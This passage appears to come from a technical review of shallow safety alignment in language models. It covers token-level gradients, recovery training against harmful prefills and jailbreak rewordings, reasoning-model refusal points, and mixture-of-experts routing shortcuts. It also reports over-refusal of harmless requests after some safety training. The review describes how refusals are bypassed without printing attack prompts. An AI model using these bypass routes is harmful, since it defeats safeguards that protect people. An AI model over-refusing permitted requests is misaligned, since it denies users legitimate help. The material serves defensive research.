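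The gradient of the loss shows why training tends to stop there. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The model computes $p$ from a score $z$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the gradient with respect to the correct token's score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=p-1$$

If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, the gradient on that word's score is $-0.9$, which raises the score strongly. If it gives a late word a probability of 0.99, because the refusal is well under way, the gradient is $-0.01$, which is 90 times smaller in magnitude.

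#### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a formal argument. They call a model autoregressively consistent on some text if, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They then prove two propositions about such a model at the start of safety training:

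- At positions after $t_c$, the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how fast the scores can change with the weights.
- In both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the dominant contributions to the gradient of the loss therefore come from positions up to $t_c$.

A further theorem extends the result to many training steps, provided that the weights move only a short distance in total.

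The propositions require the model to be nearly certain of each late token, and real models are less certain. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models assigned to each next token in refusals and harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language and do not treat the measurements as confirming the idealised assumption. The bound is $0.14C$ with $\epsilon=0.01$, but with $\epsilon=0.5$ it is $C$, which is uninformative because it holds for any model at any position. The cross-entropy gradient at a probability of 0.5 is $-0.5$, more than half as strong as at 0.1, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones.

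So small gradients are probably only part of the explanation. Some of the remaining gradient at late positions must concern wording, since a refusal can continue in many equally good ways. More importantly, late positions in supervised fine-tuning always follow a refusal. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write examples in which a response begins to help with a harmful request and then declines. The model therefore gets no training in how to stop once it has begun to help, however large the late gradients are.

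DPO does include harmful answers, as the dispreferred responses, but training can also reduce the DPO loss by changing only the probability of the first token. The shift $s(y)$ in the DPO formula is a sum over tokens. If training lowers the log-probability of the first harmful token by 10 and changes nothing else, the shift for the whole answer is $-10$. The loss would be the same if that decrease were spread across every token in the answer.

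#### Two other explanations

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. Once the model has learned to refuse, few of these begin harmfully, so it gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Young (2026) adds a mathematical reason in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proving that a token position contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm of the finished response, given the tokens so far. Suppose that half of a model's responses open with a refusal and always end harmlessly, while the other half open helpfully and always end in harm. The first token moves the expected harm from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. Later tokens don't change it, so they contribute nothing to the gradient.

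Young concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment when the opening determines whether a response is harmful. However, the proof that later predictions stay close to the base model's assumes that each position has its own parameters. In a transformer, positions share parameters, so a change made for the first token can affect predictions at other positions. The theory also implies that training would change predictions further into a response if its harmfulness depended on something late, such as the last in a series of actions.

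Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, instead attribute shallow alignment to the position of tokens in a response. They argue that gradients weaken along the response because later tokens depend on longer contexts, while early tokens influence everything that follows. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the chat model's divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. They also counted "base-favoured" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the chat model. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, mostly punctuation and formatting.

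Bach and colleagues treat these tokens as signs of unfinished training. But probabilities must add up to 1, so whenever two models disagree, each will give some tokens a higher probability than the other does, and the count was highest at the positions that training had changed most. The falling divergence fits either explanation. A better test is to make an unlikely token the correct one at a late position. If Lyu and colleagues are right, such a token should produce a strong gradient wherever it occurs, and training on it should work.

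### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues had already tried training of this kind. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples the refusal came straight after the request, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own original responses, so that it would not change how it handled those. They then supplied the start of a harmful answer to new copies of the test and measured how often Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful output:

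| Harmful tokens supplied | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. In a test of general helpfulness, a judge preferred the model's responses to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down only slightly from 51.8%. The success of so few examples suggests that ordinary safety data lacks examples of recovery, and that position is not the main obstacle.

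Young's analysis gives a similar reason to expect recovery training to work. A reward for returning to safe behaviour at late positions raises the log-odds of doing so by a fixed amount. If that amount is 5, a model's chance of beginning to recover rises from 1% to 60%.

Recovery learned at the start of a response carries over only partly to the middle. Lyu and colleagues tested models on responses that had already begun as refusals before turning harmful. They compared ordinary refusal training, recovery from harmful openings, and recovery from harmful passages placed at the point in a refusal where the model was most likely to continue them. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B Chat then produced harmful output:

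| Training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Harmful passage midway, 25 tokens | Harmful passage midway, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from midway passages | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on openings removed about three-quarters of the failures after a short midway passage, although the training included no such examples. Training on midway passages generalised better in this model. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the failure rate after a short harmful opening was 13.8% with training on midway passages, compared with 7.1% with training on openings.

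Bach and colleagues tried a different remedy. They penalised tokens that the base model favours in harmful contexts, and used a second loss to keep the model close to a slightly exaggerated version of itself. The share of harmful outputs after a harmful opening fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama 2 7B the share was 0.5%, only slightly below the 0.8% they measured for Qi and colleagues' simpler method.

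### Protecting the first tokens during later fine-tuning

If refusal depends on a few opening tokens, later fine-tuning can weaken it by shifting just those tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a loss that restrains the early tokens more than the late ones. Let $d_t$ be the amount by which fine-tuning has already raised the log-probability of the training token at position $t$. The new loss multiplies the usual gradient by

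$$w_t=2\,\sigma(-\beta_t d_t)$$

At first $d_t=0$, so $w_t=1$ and training proceeds as normal. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 1, $w_t$ is about 0.24 for the second token but 0.95 for the tenth. This method limits changes to the model's outputs, whereas the anchoring methods in the previous section limit changes to its parameters.

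They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, which initially gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests, on four kinds of data:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, usual loss | Harmful answers, restrained loss | Task score, usual loss | Task score, restrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
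| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Restraining the first five tokens preserved most of the refusals, which is further evidence that refusal depends on them. It reduced performance slightly on two of the harmless tasks and more in mathematics. But this method only protects an opening that the model has already learned, so it doesn't help when a response gets past that opening.

### Moving the decision before the reply

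In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text will control the response, and try to improve that text. Their model first writes a line assessing what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, and finally a reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation, which a simple rule can check.

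The training data combined equal numbers of harmless conversations and conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns. Ma and colleagues tested the models on five sets of such harmful conversations, and on two sets of harmless requests that sound risky (XSTest and XSB):

| Model | Version | Safe responses | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
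| | With instructions to assess and decide | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| | After training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| | With instructions to assess and decide | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| | After training | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Scores on general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Ma and colleagues describe the increase in over-refusal as modest, but both trained models declined more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from refusing more requests that sound dangerous, whether or not they are harmful. When an AI judge was used for the reward, Qwen3 over-refused less (42.6% on XSB) but was also less safe (87.6%).

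The explicit decision contributes most to safety. When Ma and colleagues trained a version without the decision line, safety fell on every test set, and on conversations written by people it fell below the original model's level. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety much less. Even an untrained model replied safely every time the researchers set its decision to "refuse".

Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less and less after it. The behaviour is therefore still concentrated, but in a passage that the developer can read and train directly. The later part of the reply remains vulnerable. When a reply began harmfully despite a decision to refuse, the trained Llama model usually recovered if the harmful part was short, but the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than the untrained one.

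### Whether reasoning models show the same pattern

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so their output no longer begins with the answer. Measuring the per-token divergence between a model and its base version requires the weights of both, and the developers of the leading closed models release neither. The published measurements come from smaller open models and are inconsistent with each other.

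*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method for training reasoning models on safety and reports that the trained model's divergence from its base version stays high throughout the output on safety prompts and low on general ones. Safety training can therefore change a whole response. But this doesn't show that the model could recover from a bad start, because a model that reasons about safety at length will differ from its base version throughout, whether or not it could recover.

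Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point in a chain of thought at which it becomes fixed whether the model will refuse or comply. They used prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, depending on its reasoning. They cut the chains of thought off after each sentence, had the model finish them ten times, and checked how much the results varied. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often fixed the outcome. Of two openings with almost the same meaning, one could lead to refusal in all 15 continuations and the other to compliance in nearly all 15. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

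The difference may come from training. The DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning and has no documented safety training of its own, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about its safety policies. The comparison covers only two models, so other differences between them could also be responsible.

Refusal can also fail at the end of a model's reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high during the chain of thought, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. A small set of attention heads contributed to the drop, and disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate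 of harmful answers below 10%. The poorly aligned models seem to recognise a harmful request and then fail to refuse it. Yin and colleagues repaired this with less than 2% of the usual safety data by choosing the examples with the largest drop.

Bach and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3 8B when its responses began harmfully. Of 384 responses, 145 included explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were harmful, usually because the reasoning came after the harmful content. After they trained the model, 231 responses included such reasoning, and 196 of those were safe.

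## Experts that safety training leaves unchanged in mixture-of-experts models

Safety training can leave some experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model unchanged, because each token updates only the experts that the router chose for it. Even an expert that is updated may keep its harmful behaviour, because training can lower the loss by routing harmful requests to other experts.

### Why an unused expert gets no update

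Suppose a layer has $N$ experts, $E_1$ to $E_N$. In the standard design, as *RouterInterp* (2026) describes it, the router computes a score $h_i(x)$ for each expert from the incoming vector $x$. It converts these scores into routing weights $g_i(x)$ that add up to 1, and keeps the set $\mathcal{T}(x)$ of the $k$ experts with the largest ones. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those experts produce:

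$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{h_j(x)}},\qquad y(x)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}(x)}g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of expert $i$, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to them is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_{x\,:\,i\in\mathcal{T}(x)}g_i(x)\left(\frac{\partial E_i(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y(x)}$$

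Only the tokens that the router sends to expert $i$ contribute to the sum. *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) derives a gradient with the same property for a design in which experts choose tokens.

For example, suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and $-1$, which give routing weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If $k=2$, the layer uses only the first two. Changing the parameters of the third or fourth expert would not change the output for this token, so the gradients for those parameters are zero. The first expert's gradient is about 2.7 times as large as the second's, other things being equal.

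The router's training usually has a similar limit. According to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), the conventional method passes gradients only through the selected experts, but an alternative passes them to the routing weights of all experts.

Like other unchanged weights, an expert that safety training never updates may still be safe, because attention and the model's other shared parts learn from every token.

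#### How likely safety training is to miss an expert

Suppose the router uses a certain expert for one token in 100,000, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that a safety dataset of $n$ tokens never reaches this expert is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{n}\approx e^{-n/100{,}000}$$

The chance that training never uses this expert is about 37% with 100,000 tokens, but only 0.005% with a million. The 110,000 safety prompts in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning would exceed a million tokens even at ten tokens each. A safety dataset that large would therefore almost certainly use this expert at least once, if uses were independent. But a million tokens would use it only about ten times on average, which may be too few to correct it.

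In practice, uses of an expert are unlikely to be independent of each other. If an expert mainly processes one language, even a very large safety dataset in other languages might never activate it, so the dataset's coverage matters more than its size.

Developers also try to prevent experts from becoming this rare. Without intervention, as *RouterInterp* notes, MoE models tend to use only a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, so developers usually add a loss that encourages even use. If use were perfectly even, each expert would process the following share of tokens:

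| Model | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Share of tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.25% |

An expert used once in 100,000 tokens would be used 6,250 times less often than the average expert in Qwen3. However, a balancing loss evens out expert use across the data developers apply it to, and does not guarantee even use on a later safety dataset, which covers a much narrower range of text.

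### The routing shortcut

Safety training can also fail to correct an expert that it does reach. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a routing shortcut, in which the safety loss falls because the router sends harmful requests to experts that were already safe.

Suppose a harmful request goes to two experts. The first contributes $2$, which pushes the model towards giving instructions, and the second contributes $-2$, which pushes it towards refusing. If the routing weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the total is $0.7\times2-0.3\times2=0.8$, and the model answers. Training could correct the first expert so that it also contributes $-2$, which would make the total $-2$ whatever the routing. Or it could swap the two routing weights, which would make the total $-0.8$ without changing either expert. The model refuses in both cases.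 But if a different wording brings back the old routing weights, the model whose routing weights were swapped will answer again.

#### How RASA corrects experts

Liang and colleagues designed a method called RASA to train the experts directly. It uses pairs of harmful requests with the same purpose: a plain version that the model refuses, and a reworded version that it answers. Each round of training has four steps:

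1. Run the current model on the pairs and discard any pair in which it answers the plain request or refuses the reworded one.
2. Find the experts that the router uses more for the reworded requests than for the plain ones.
3. Freeze the router and all the other experts, and train the selected experts to refuse the reworded requests.
4. Freeze all the experts, and train the router to treat the reworded requests more like the plain ones.

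The score for selecting expert $e$ in layer $l$ is the difference between two frequencies:

$$\Delta_{l,e}=P(\text{used}\mid\text{reworded})-P(\text{used}\mid\text{plain})$$

If the router uses an expert for 30% of the reworded inputs and 12% of the plain ones, the expert's score is 0.18. RASA selects about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer. The router is frozen in the third step, so training can't lower the loss by sending the requests to other experts.

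The fourth step reduces the divergence between the average routing weights for plain requests, $\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{plain}}$, and those for reworded requests, across all $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{plain}}\,\Vert\,\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{reworded}}\right)$$

Liang and colleagues included this step because the selected experts are not a complete list, and an unfamiliar wording might otherwise reach an expert they had not corrected. They ran three rounds, alternating equally between the experts and the router.

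#### Restoring the original routing

To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded how the original OLMoE model routed each reworded request. They then forced the trained models to use the same routes while reading the request, and let them write their responses as usual. If safety training had corrected the experts, the models should still have refused. The table gives the harmlessness rate for three kinds of rewording:

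| Rewording | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Fictional framing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

After full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, the model's safety depended heavily on its new routing. Restoring the routing from before fine-tuning lowered the harmlessness rate by 0.38 to 0.46. The same change after RASA lowered it by 0.04 to 0.06.

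Even after the drop, however, the fully fine-tuned model kept between about a quarter and a half of its improvement over the original. Full fine-tuning must therefore have corrected something besides the routing, and Liang and colleagues accept that it repaired some experts.

The comparison with RASA also somewhat exaggerates the difference between the methods. Full fine-tuning had moved the routing five to nine times as far from the original as RASA had, measured by KL divergence, so restoring the original routing was a much larger change. A model whose experts and router were trained together might work badly with any unfamiliar routing. Applying an equally large but random routing change would show how much of the drop comes simply from the routing being unfamiliar.

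It is also unclear how much full fine-tuning bypassed the experts that RASA selects, since it reduced their use by only 15% to 18%. The rest of full fine-tuning's effect may come from changes in which other experts the model used alongside them.

Full fine-tuning was a rather extreme form of safety training in these experiments. When the changes reported by Liang and colleagues are added to RASA's scores, the over-refusal rates are 72% to 100% for OLMoE and 50% to 97% for Qwen3. OLMoE also scored 27 to 63 percentage points lower in school mathematics than it did with RASA. A model that refuses nearly every sensitive request will get a high harmlessness rate without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety training that includes enough harmless requests to prevent over-refusal might depend on routing more or less than full fine-tuning did here.

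#### Whether RASA selects the right experts

Liang and colleagues tested whether the selected experts were necessary by restoring their original parameters in the RASA-trained model. The harmlessness rate fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 0.92.

This result shows that RASA's improvement is stored in the experts it trained, as we would expect, but not that those experts caused the original harm. RASA had trained only the selected experts, so restoring them undid most of the training, while a random set would consist mainly of experts that had never changed.

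The stronger test was whether correcting these experts is sufficient to make the model safer. Copying only the corrected experts into the original model, while keeping its own router, raised its harmlessness rate from 0.10 to 0.74. Correcting a minority of the experts was therefore enough to provide most of the safety gain without any rerouting.

However, experts other than the selected ones may also work. When Liang and colleagues applied the same training to randomly chosen experts, the models also became almost completely harmless on the rewording used in training. They interpret this result as another case of the shortcut, but it also fits the suggestion from the work on safety regions that many different subsets can be enough to produce refusals. Over-refusal was much higher with random experts, at 34% to 93%, compared with 9% to 24% when RASA chose them. Selection therefore seems to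 matter more for keeping refusals specific to harmful requests than for producing them.

The benefit of correcting experts also depended on the wording of the training requests. After training on altered text alone, OLMoE's harmlessness rate was 1.00 on altered text, but only 0.18 on fictional framing and 0.20 on persuasion. The sets of experts selected for the three kinds of rewording partly overlapped, with an intersection over union of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with about 0.07 for random sets. Training on all three kinds together gave a harmlessness rate of 0.98 to 1.00 on each.

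Even with RASA, the models still gave some harmful responses. On human-written, multi-turn harmful conversations, RASA raised the harmlessness rate from 0.18 to 0.68 in OLMoE and from 0.06 to 0.76 in Qwen3. On conversations that adapted to the model's replies, a multi-turn version of RASA reached a harmlessness rate of only 0.45 to 0.55 in OLMoE. Liang and colleagues could not determine whether the remaining failures came from routing or from experts that had not been corrected enough.

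### Experts needed for refusal and experts in need of repair

Researchers use "safety-critical expert" with opposite meanings. In RASA, it means an expert that needs repair because the router uses it more when the model answers a harmful request. *SAFEX* (2025) uses the term for an expert needed for refusal, and reports that refusals in several MoE models depend heavily on a few of these. A developer would want to change the first kind of expert but protect the second.

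#### Keeping requests on their original routes

If a model relies on certain experts to refuse harmful requests, later training can weaken its safety by routing those requests to other experts. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this routing drift as the KL divergence between a model's routing weights before and after fine-tuning, at the last token of a harmful request. The routing drifted even when they fine-tuned three models on 5,500 ordinary instructions, and greater drift was associated with more unsafe answers.

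Their method, SafeMoE, penalises this drift on 100 harmful requests during fine-tuning. They trained OLMoE to summarise dialogues, using 5,000 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. The share of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 62% with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 5% with SafeMoE, and the summaries scored almost as well (48.9 rather than 49.3). SafeMoE was less effective when they trained OLMoE to write database queries, where 17% of answers were unsafe with it and 64% without it.

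Kim and colleagues reduced routing drift directly and harmful answers became rarer, which is better evidence than a correlation. But the router chooses experts based on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, so penalising routing drift may also preserve how those layers represent harmful requests. That would help the model refuse even if the choice of experts did not matter.

Like the anchoring methods for dense models, SafeMoE can preserve only the safety a model already has. Liang and colleagues applied it to OLMoE with the three kinds of rewording and found harmlessness rates of 0.53, 0.18 and 0.30, only slightly above the original 0.47, 0.10 and 0.24. If a model's initial safety came partly from a routing shortcut, SafeMoE would preserve the shortcut too.

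#### Training only the router

A different method, also called SafeMoE, controls unsafe experts entirely through routing. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (*Dialectics of Alignment*, 2026) added 18 small experts to Mistral 7B, a model without MoE layers. They trained each expert on harmful answers from a different category, then froze all the experts and trained only the routers on 800 safe and informative answers.

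The share of safe responses rose from 17.4% in the original model to 90.8%. The safe answers used in training covered only four of the 18 categories, yet more than 80% of responses in every category were safe. A small change in routing can therefore alter a model's behaviour well beyond the topics in its safety data. On a test of harmless requests that often provoke refusals, the model declined only 1.86%, though it got worse at general knowledge and school mathematics.

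Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the experts kept their harmful knowledge. The model's safety also depended on choosing experts separately for each token. When the researchers instead chose experts once, based on the last token of the request, and used them for the whole response, the model became unsafe again. The case is extreme, since the researchers had deliberately trained every added expert to give harmful answers, but it is useful because the model would still appear safe in a test of its ordinary answers.

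### Spreading safety over more experts

If refusal depends on a few experts, a model has little protection when the router doesn't choose them. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes to reduce this risk by training more experts to respond safely. It reports that safety-related requests use a narrower set of experts than general requests do, which leaves many other experts that could help the model respond safely.

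They do not recommend training all of these experts, though. They argue that the rarest are costly to use for safety, for two reasons.

#### The cost of changing the routing

Teaching a rarely used expert to refuse does little good unless the router starts sending harmful requests to it. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the router uses the expert, $\Delta\phi$ the change in the router's parameters, and $\delta$ the size of the desired shift in routing. Sun and colleagues derive the bound

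$$\lVert\Delta\phi\rVert_2\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\delta}{\sqrt{C\,p_i}}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on how quickly the router's scores can change with its parameters. An expert that is 100 times rarer needs a change at least 10 times as large.

This bound comes from an approximation that holds only for small changes. As the expert becomes more common, its probability becomes easier to raise. In a second calculation that covers larger changes, Sun and colleagues find that the expert's score must rise by about $\log(p_{\text{target}}/p_i)$. Raising an expert's probability to 0.1 requires an increase of about 2.3 if it starts at 0.01 and 6.9 if it starts at 0.0001. The rarer expert therefore needs an increase three times as large, which is a much smaller obstacle than the first bound suggests.

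#### The risk to other abilities

The second argument concerns damage to ordinary abilities. Let $\Delta\theta_i$ be the change in an expert's parameters, $\bar p_i$ its average use on general text, and $\Lambda_i$ the greatest curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss can rise as those parameters move. If training starts at a minimum of the general loss $\mathcal{L}_g$, the expected damage satisfies

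$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mathcal{L}_g]\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert_2^2\;\bar p_i\,\Lambda_i$$

Sun and colleagues conclude that changing a rarely used expert is riskier than changing a common one. They assume that an expert's curvature grows faster than its use $\bar p_i$ falls, in proportion to $\bar p_i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma>1$. The risk is then proportional to $\bar p_i^{\,1-\gamma}$, which grows without limit as the expert becomes rarer. If all experts had equal curvature, changing a rare one would be safer, because fewer tokens would be affected.

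| Average use | Risk if $\gamma=1.5$ | Risk if $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |

The argument therefore depends entirely on $\gamma$. Sun and colleagues plausibly reason that experts with few training examples settle into sharper minima, but they do not derive the value of $\gamma$. The formula is also an upper bound, so a large value means that serious damage is possible but not certain. Their experiments support the argument more directly, because general abilities suffered most when they trained the experts that general requests rarely use.

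#### How MESA chooses experts

MESA ranks experts by how often a mixture of safety and general requests uses them. If $f$ is an expert's position in the ranking, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least, its cost is

$$C(f)=\frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

The setting $\alpha$ limits the penalty on the most used experts. Sun and colleagues set it to 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which puts the lowest cost at position 20, and to 10 for Qwen3, which puts it at position 27. MESA then balances this cost against how often the original model used each expert, selects 10% to 15% of the experts, and trains them together with the router. A separate penalty keeps the routing of general requests close to the original.

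So MESA spreads safety mainly to moderately common experts and deliberately avoids the rarest. It may make refusal less dependent on a few experts, but it does not correct the experts that safety data is least likely to reach.

#### The scores

Sun and colleagues compared MESA with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. WildJailbreak and Strata test whether a model responds safely to disguised harmful requests. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

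| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | Strata | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | As released | 43.40 | 70.50 | 55.95 | 42.07 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 77.70 | 92.00 | 16.15 | 31.10 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 44.10 | 64.00 | 59.06 | 37.80 |
| | MESA | 90.90 | 95.00 | 66.11 | 42.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | As released | 75.30 | 88.00 | 96.66 | 92.07 |
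| | Supervised fine-tuning | 95.00 | 88.50 | 65.58 | 89.02 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 94.40 | 96.00 | 96.36 | 88.42 |
| | MESA | 97.65 | 99.00 | 96.44 | 94.51 |

The introduction to *MESA* gives the DeepSeek model's score on Strata as 90.90%, but the results tables list that figure under WildJailbreak. The introduction also takes its scores for other methods from the WildJailbreak column, so it evidently names the wrong test. The model's Strata score is 95.00%.

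MESA has a clear advantage on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where reinforcement learning hardly improved safety. On Qwen3, reinforcement learning came within about three points of MESA on both safety tests without selecting any experts. It also scored higher than MESA on a second programming test (76.00% against 69.40%) and a test of advanced science questions (52.02% against 49.49%). A developer may therefore not need a special method for MoE models if ordinary training works well on their model.

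Sun and colleagues also trained parts of each model separately, which gives another estimate of how much changing the routing can improve safety. Training only the router raised the DeepSeek model's WildJailbreak score from 43.40% to 60.20%, while training all the experts raised it to 83.00%. In Qwen3, training only the router raised the score on WildJailbreak from 75.30% to 84.40% but lowered it on Strata from 88.00% to 78.00%. Rerouting can account for some of the gain from safety training, but it was a poor substitute for changing the experts in these models.

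The penalty on routing seems to matter more than the choice of experts for preserving Qwen3's other abilities. Training the selected experts and the router gave it a mathematics score of 49.20% without the penalty and 96.44% with it. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which scored 61.00% without the penalty and 66.11% with it.

### Whether harmful requests use different experts

When the router sends harmful requests to particular experts, it may be responding to topic or wording rather than harm, because harmful and harmless requests usually differ in all three. For instance, Sun and colleagues compared expert use on a safety dataset with use on a general one, so the narrower set of experts used on the safety dataset could reflect its narrower range of topics.

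*RASET* (2026) reports that routing follows a request's topic much more than its harmfulness. If this is generally true, a harmful question about chemistry mostly uses the same experts as a harmless one. Safety training would then change those experts only if its examples included chemistry, so a dataset with many harmful requests could still leave the experts for omitted topics unchanged.

Training the router to send only harmful requests to different experts would also be hard, because any change large enough to redirect them would tend to redirect harmless requests on the same topic. This might contribute to the high rate of over-refusal that Liang and colleagues found after full fine-tuning, although training the experts too strongly could have the same effect.

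Direct comparisons also find only modest differences in routing between harmful and harmless prompts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) recorded which experts Mixtral 8x7B used for ten prompts of each kind. The model has 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers. The 174 most used experts accounted for 80% of use on harmful prompts, compared with 176 on harmless ones. Most experts were used for both kinds, though a few were used clearly more for one. With only ten prompts in each group, some of these differences could reflect the prompts' topics.

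How often the router uses an expert is also an unreliable measure of that expert's role in refusal. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that the routers in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b use most experts about equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, while Mixtral's pattern is more varied. It also found that routing statistics poorly predict where the refusal signal lies. An expert could matter because of what it adds to the residual stream on harmful requests, even if the router uses it just as often on harmless ones.

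#### Mixtral and models with many small experts

Findings about one MoE model may not apply to another because their designs differ. In Mixtral, each expert processes a quarter of the tokens on average, so even a small safety dataset is likely to reach nearly all the experts. Siddiky's measurements support this: it took 227 of the 256 experts to account for 95% of expert use on just ten harmful prompts. A model such as Qwen3 divides similar work among many more experts, so each one gets fewer training examples and can specialise more.

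The routing shortcut also appeared in Mixtral. When Liang and colleagues restored Mixtral's original routing after full fine-tuning, the harmlessness rate fell by about 0.4, much as it had in OLMoE. Nearly all of Mixtral's experts would have received gradients, so a lack of training examples is unlikely to explain the shortcut. Ensuring that safety data reaches every expert would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

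The models differ even more in the number of possible expert combinations than in the number of experts. A layer of Mixtral can choose two of its eight experts in 28 ways, while a layer of OLMoE can choose eight of 64 in about 4.4 billion ways, and one of Qwen3 can choose eight of 128 in about 1.4 trillion. Safety training could include every combination in a layer of Mixtral, but only a tiny fraction of those in the other two models. An expert might contribute to safe responses when combined with the experts used alongside it in training, but have a different effect when combined with others. None of these studies tested that possibility separately.

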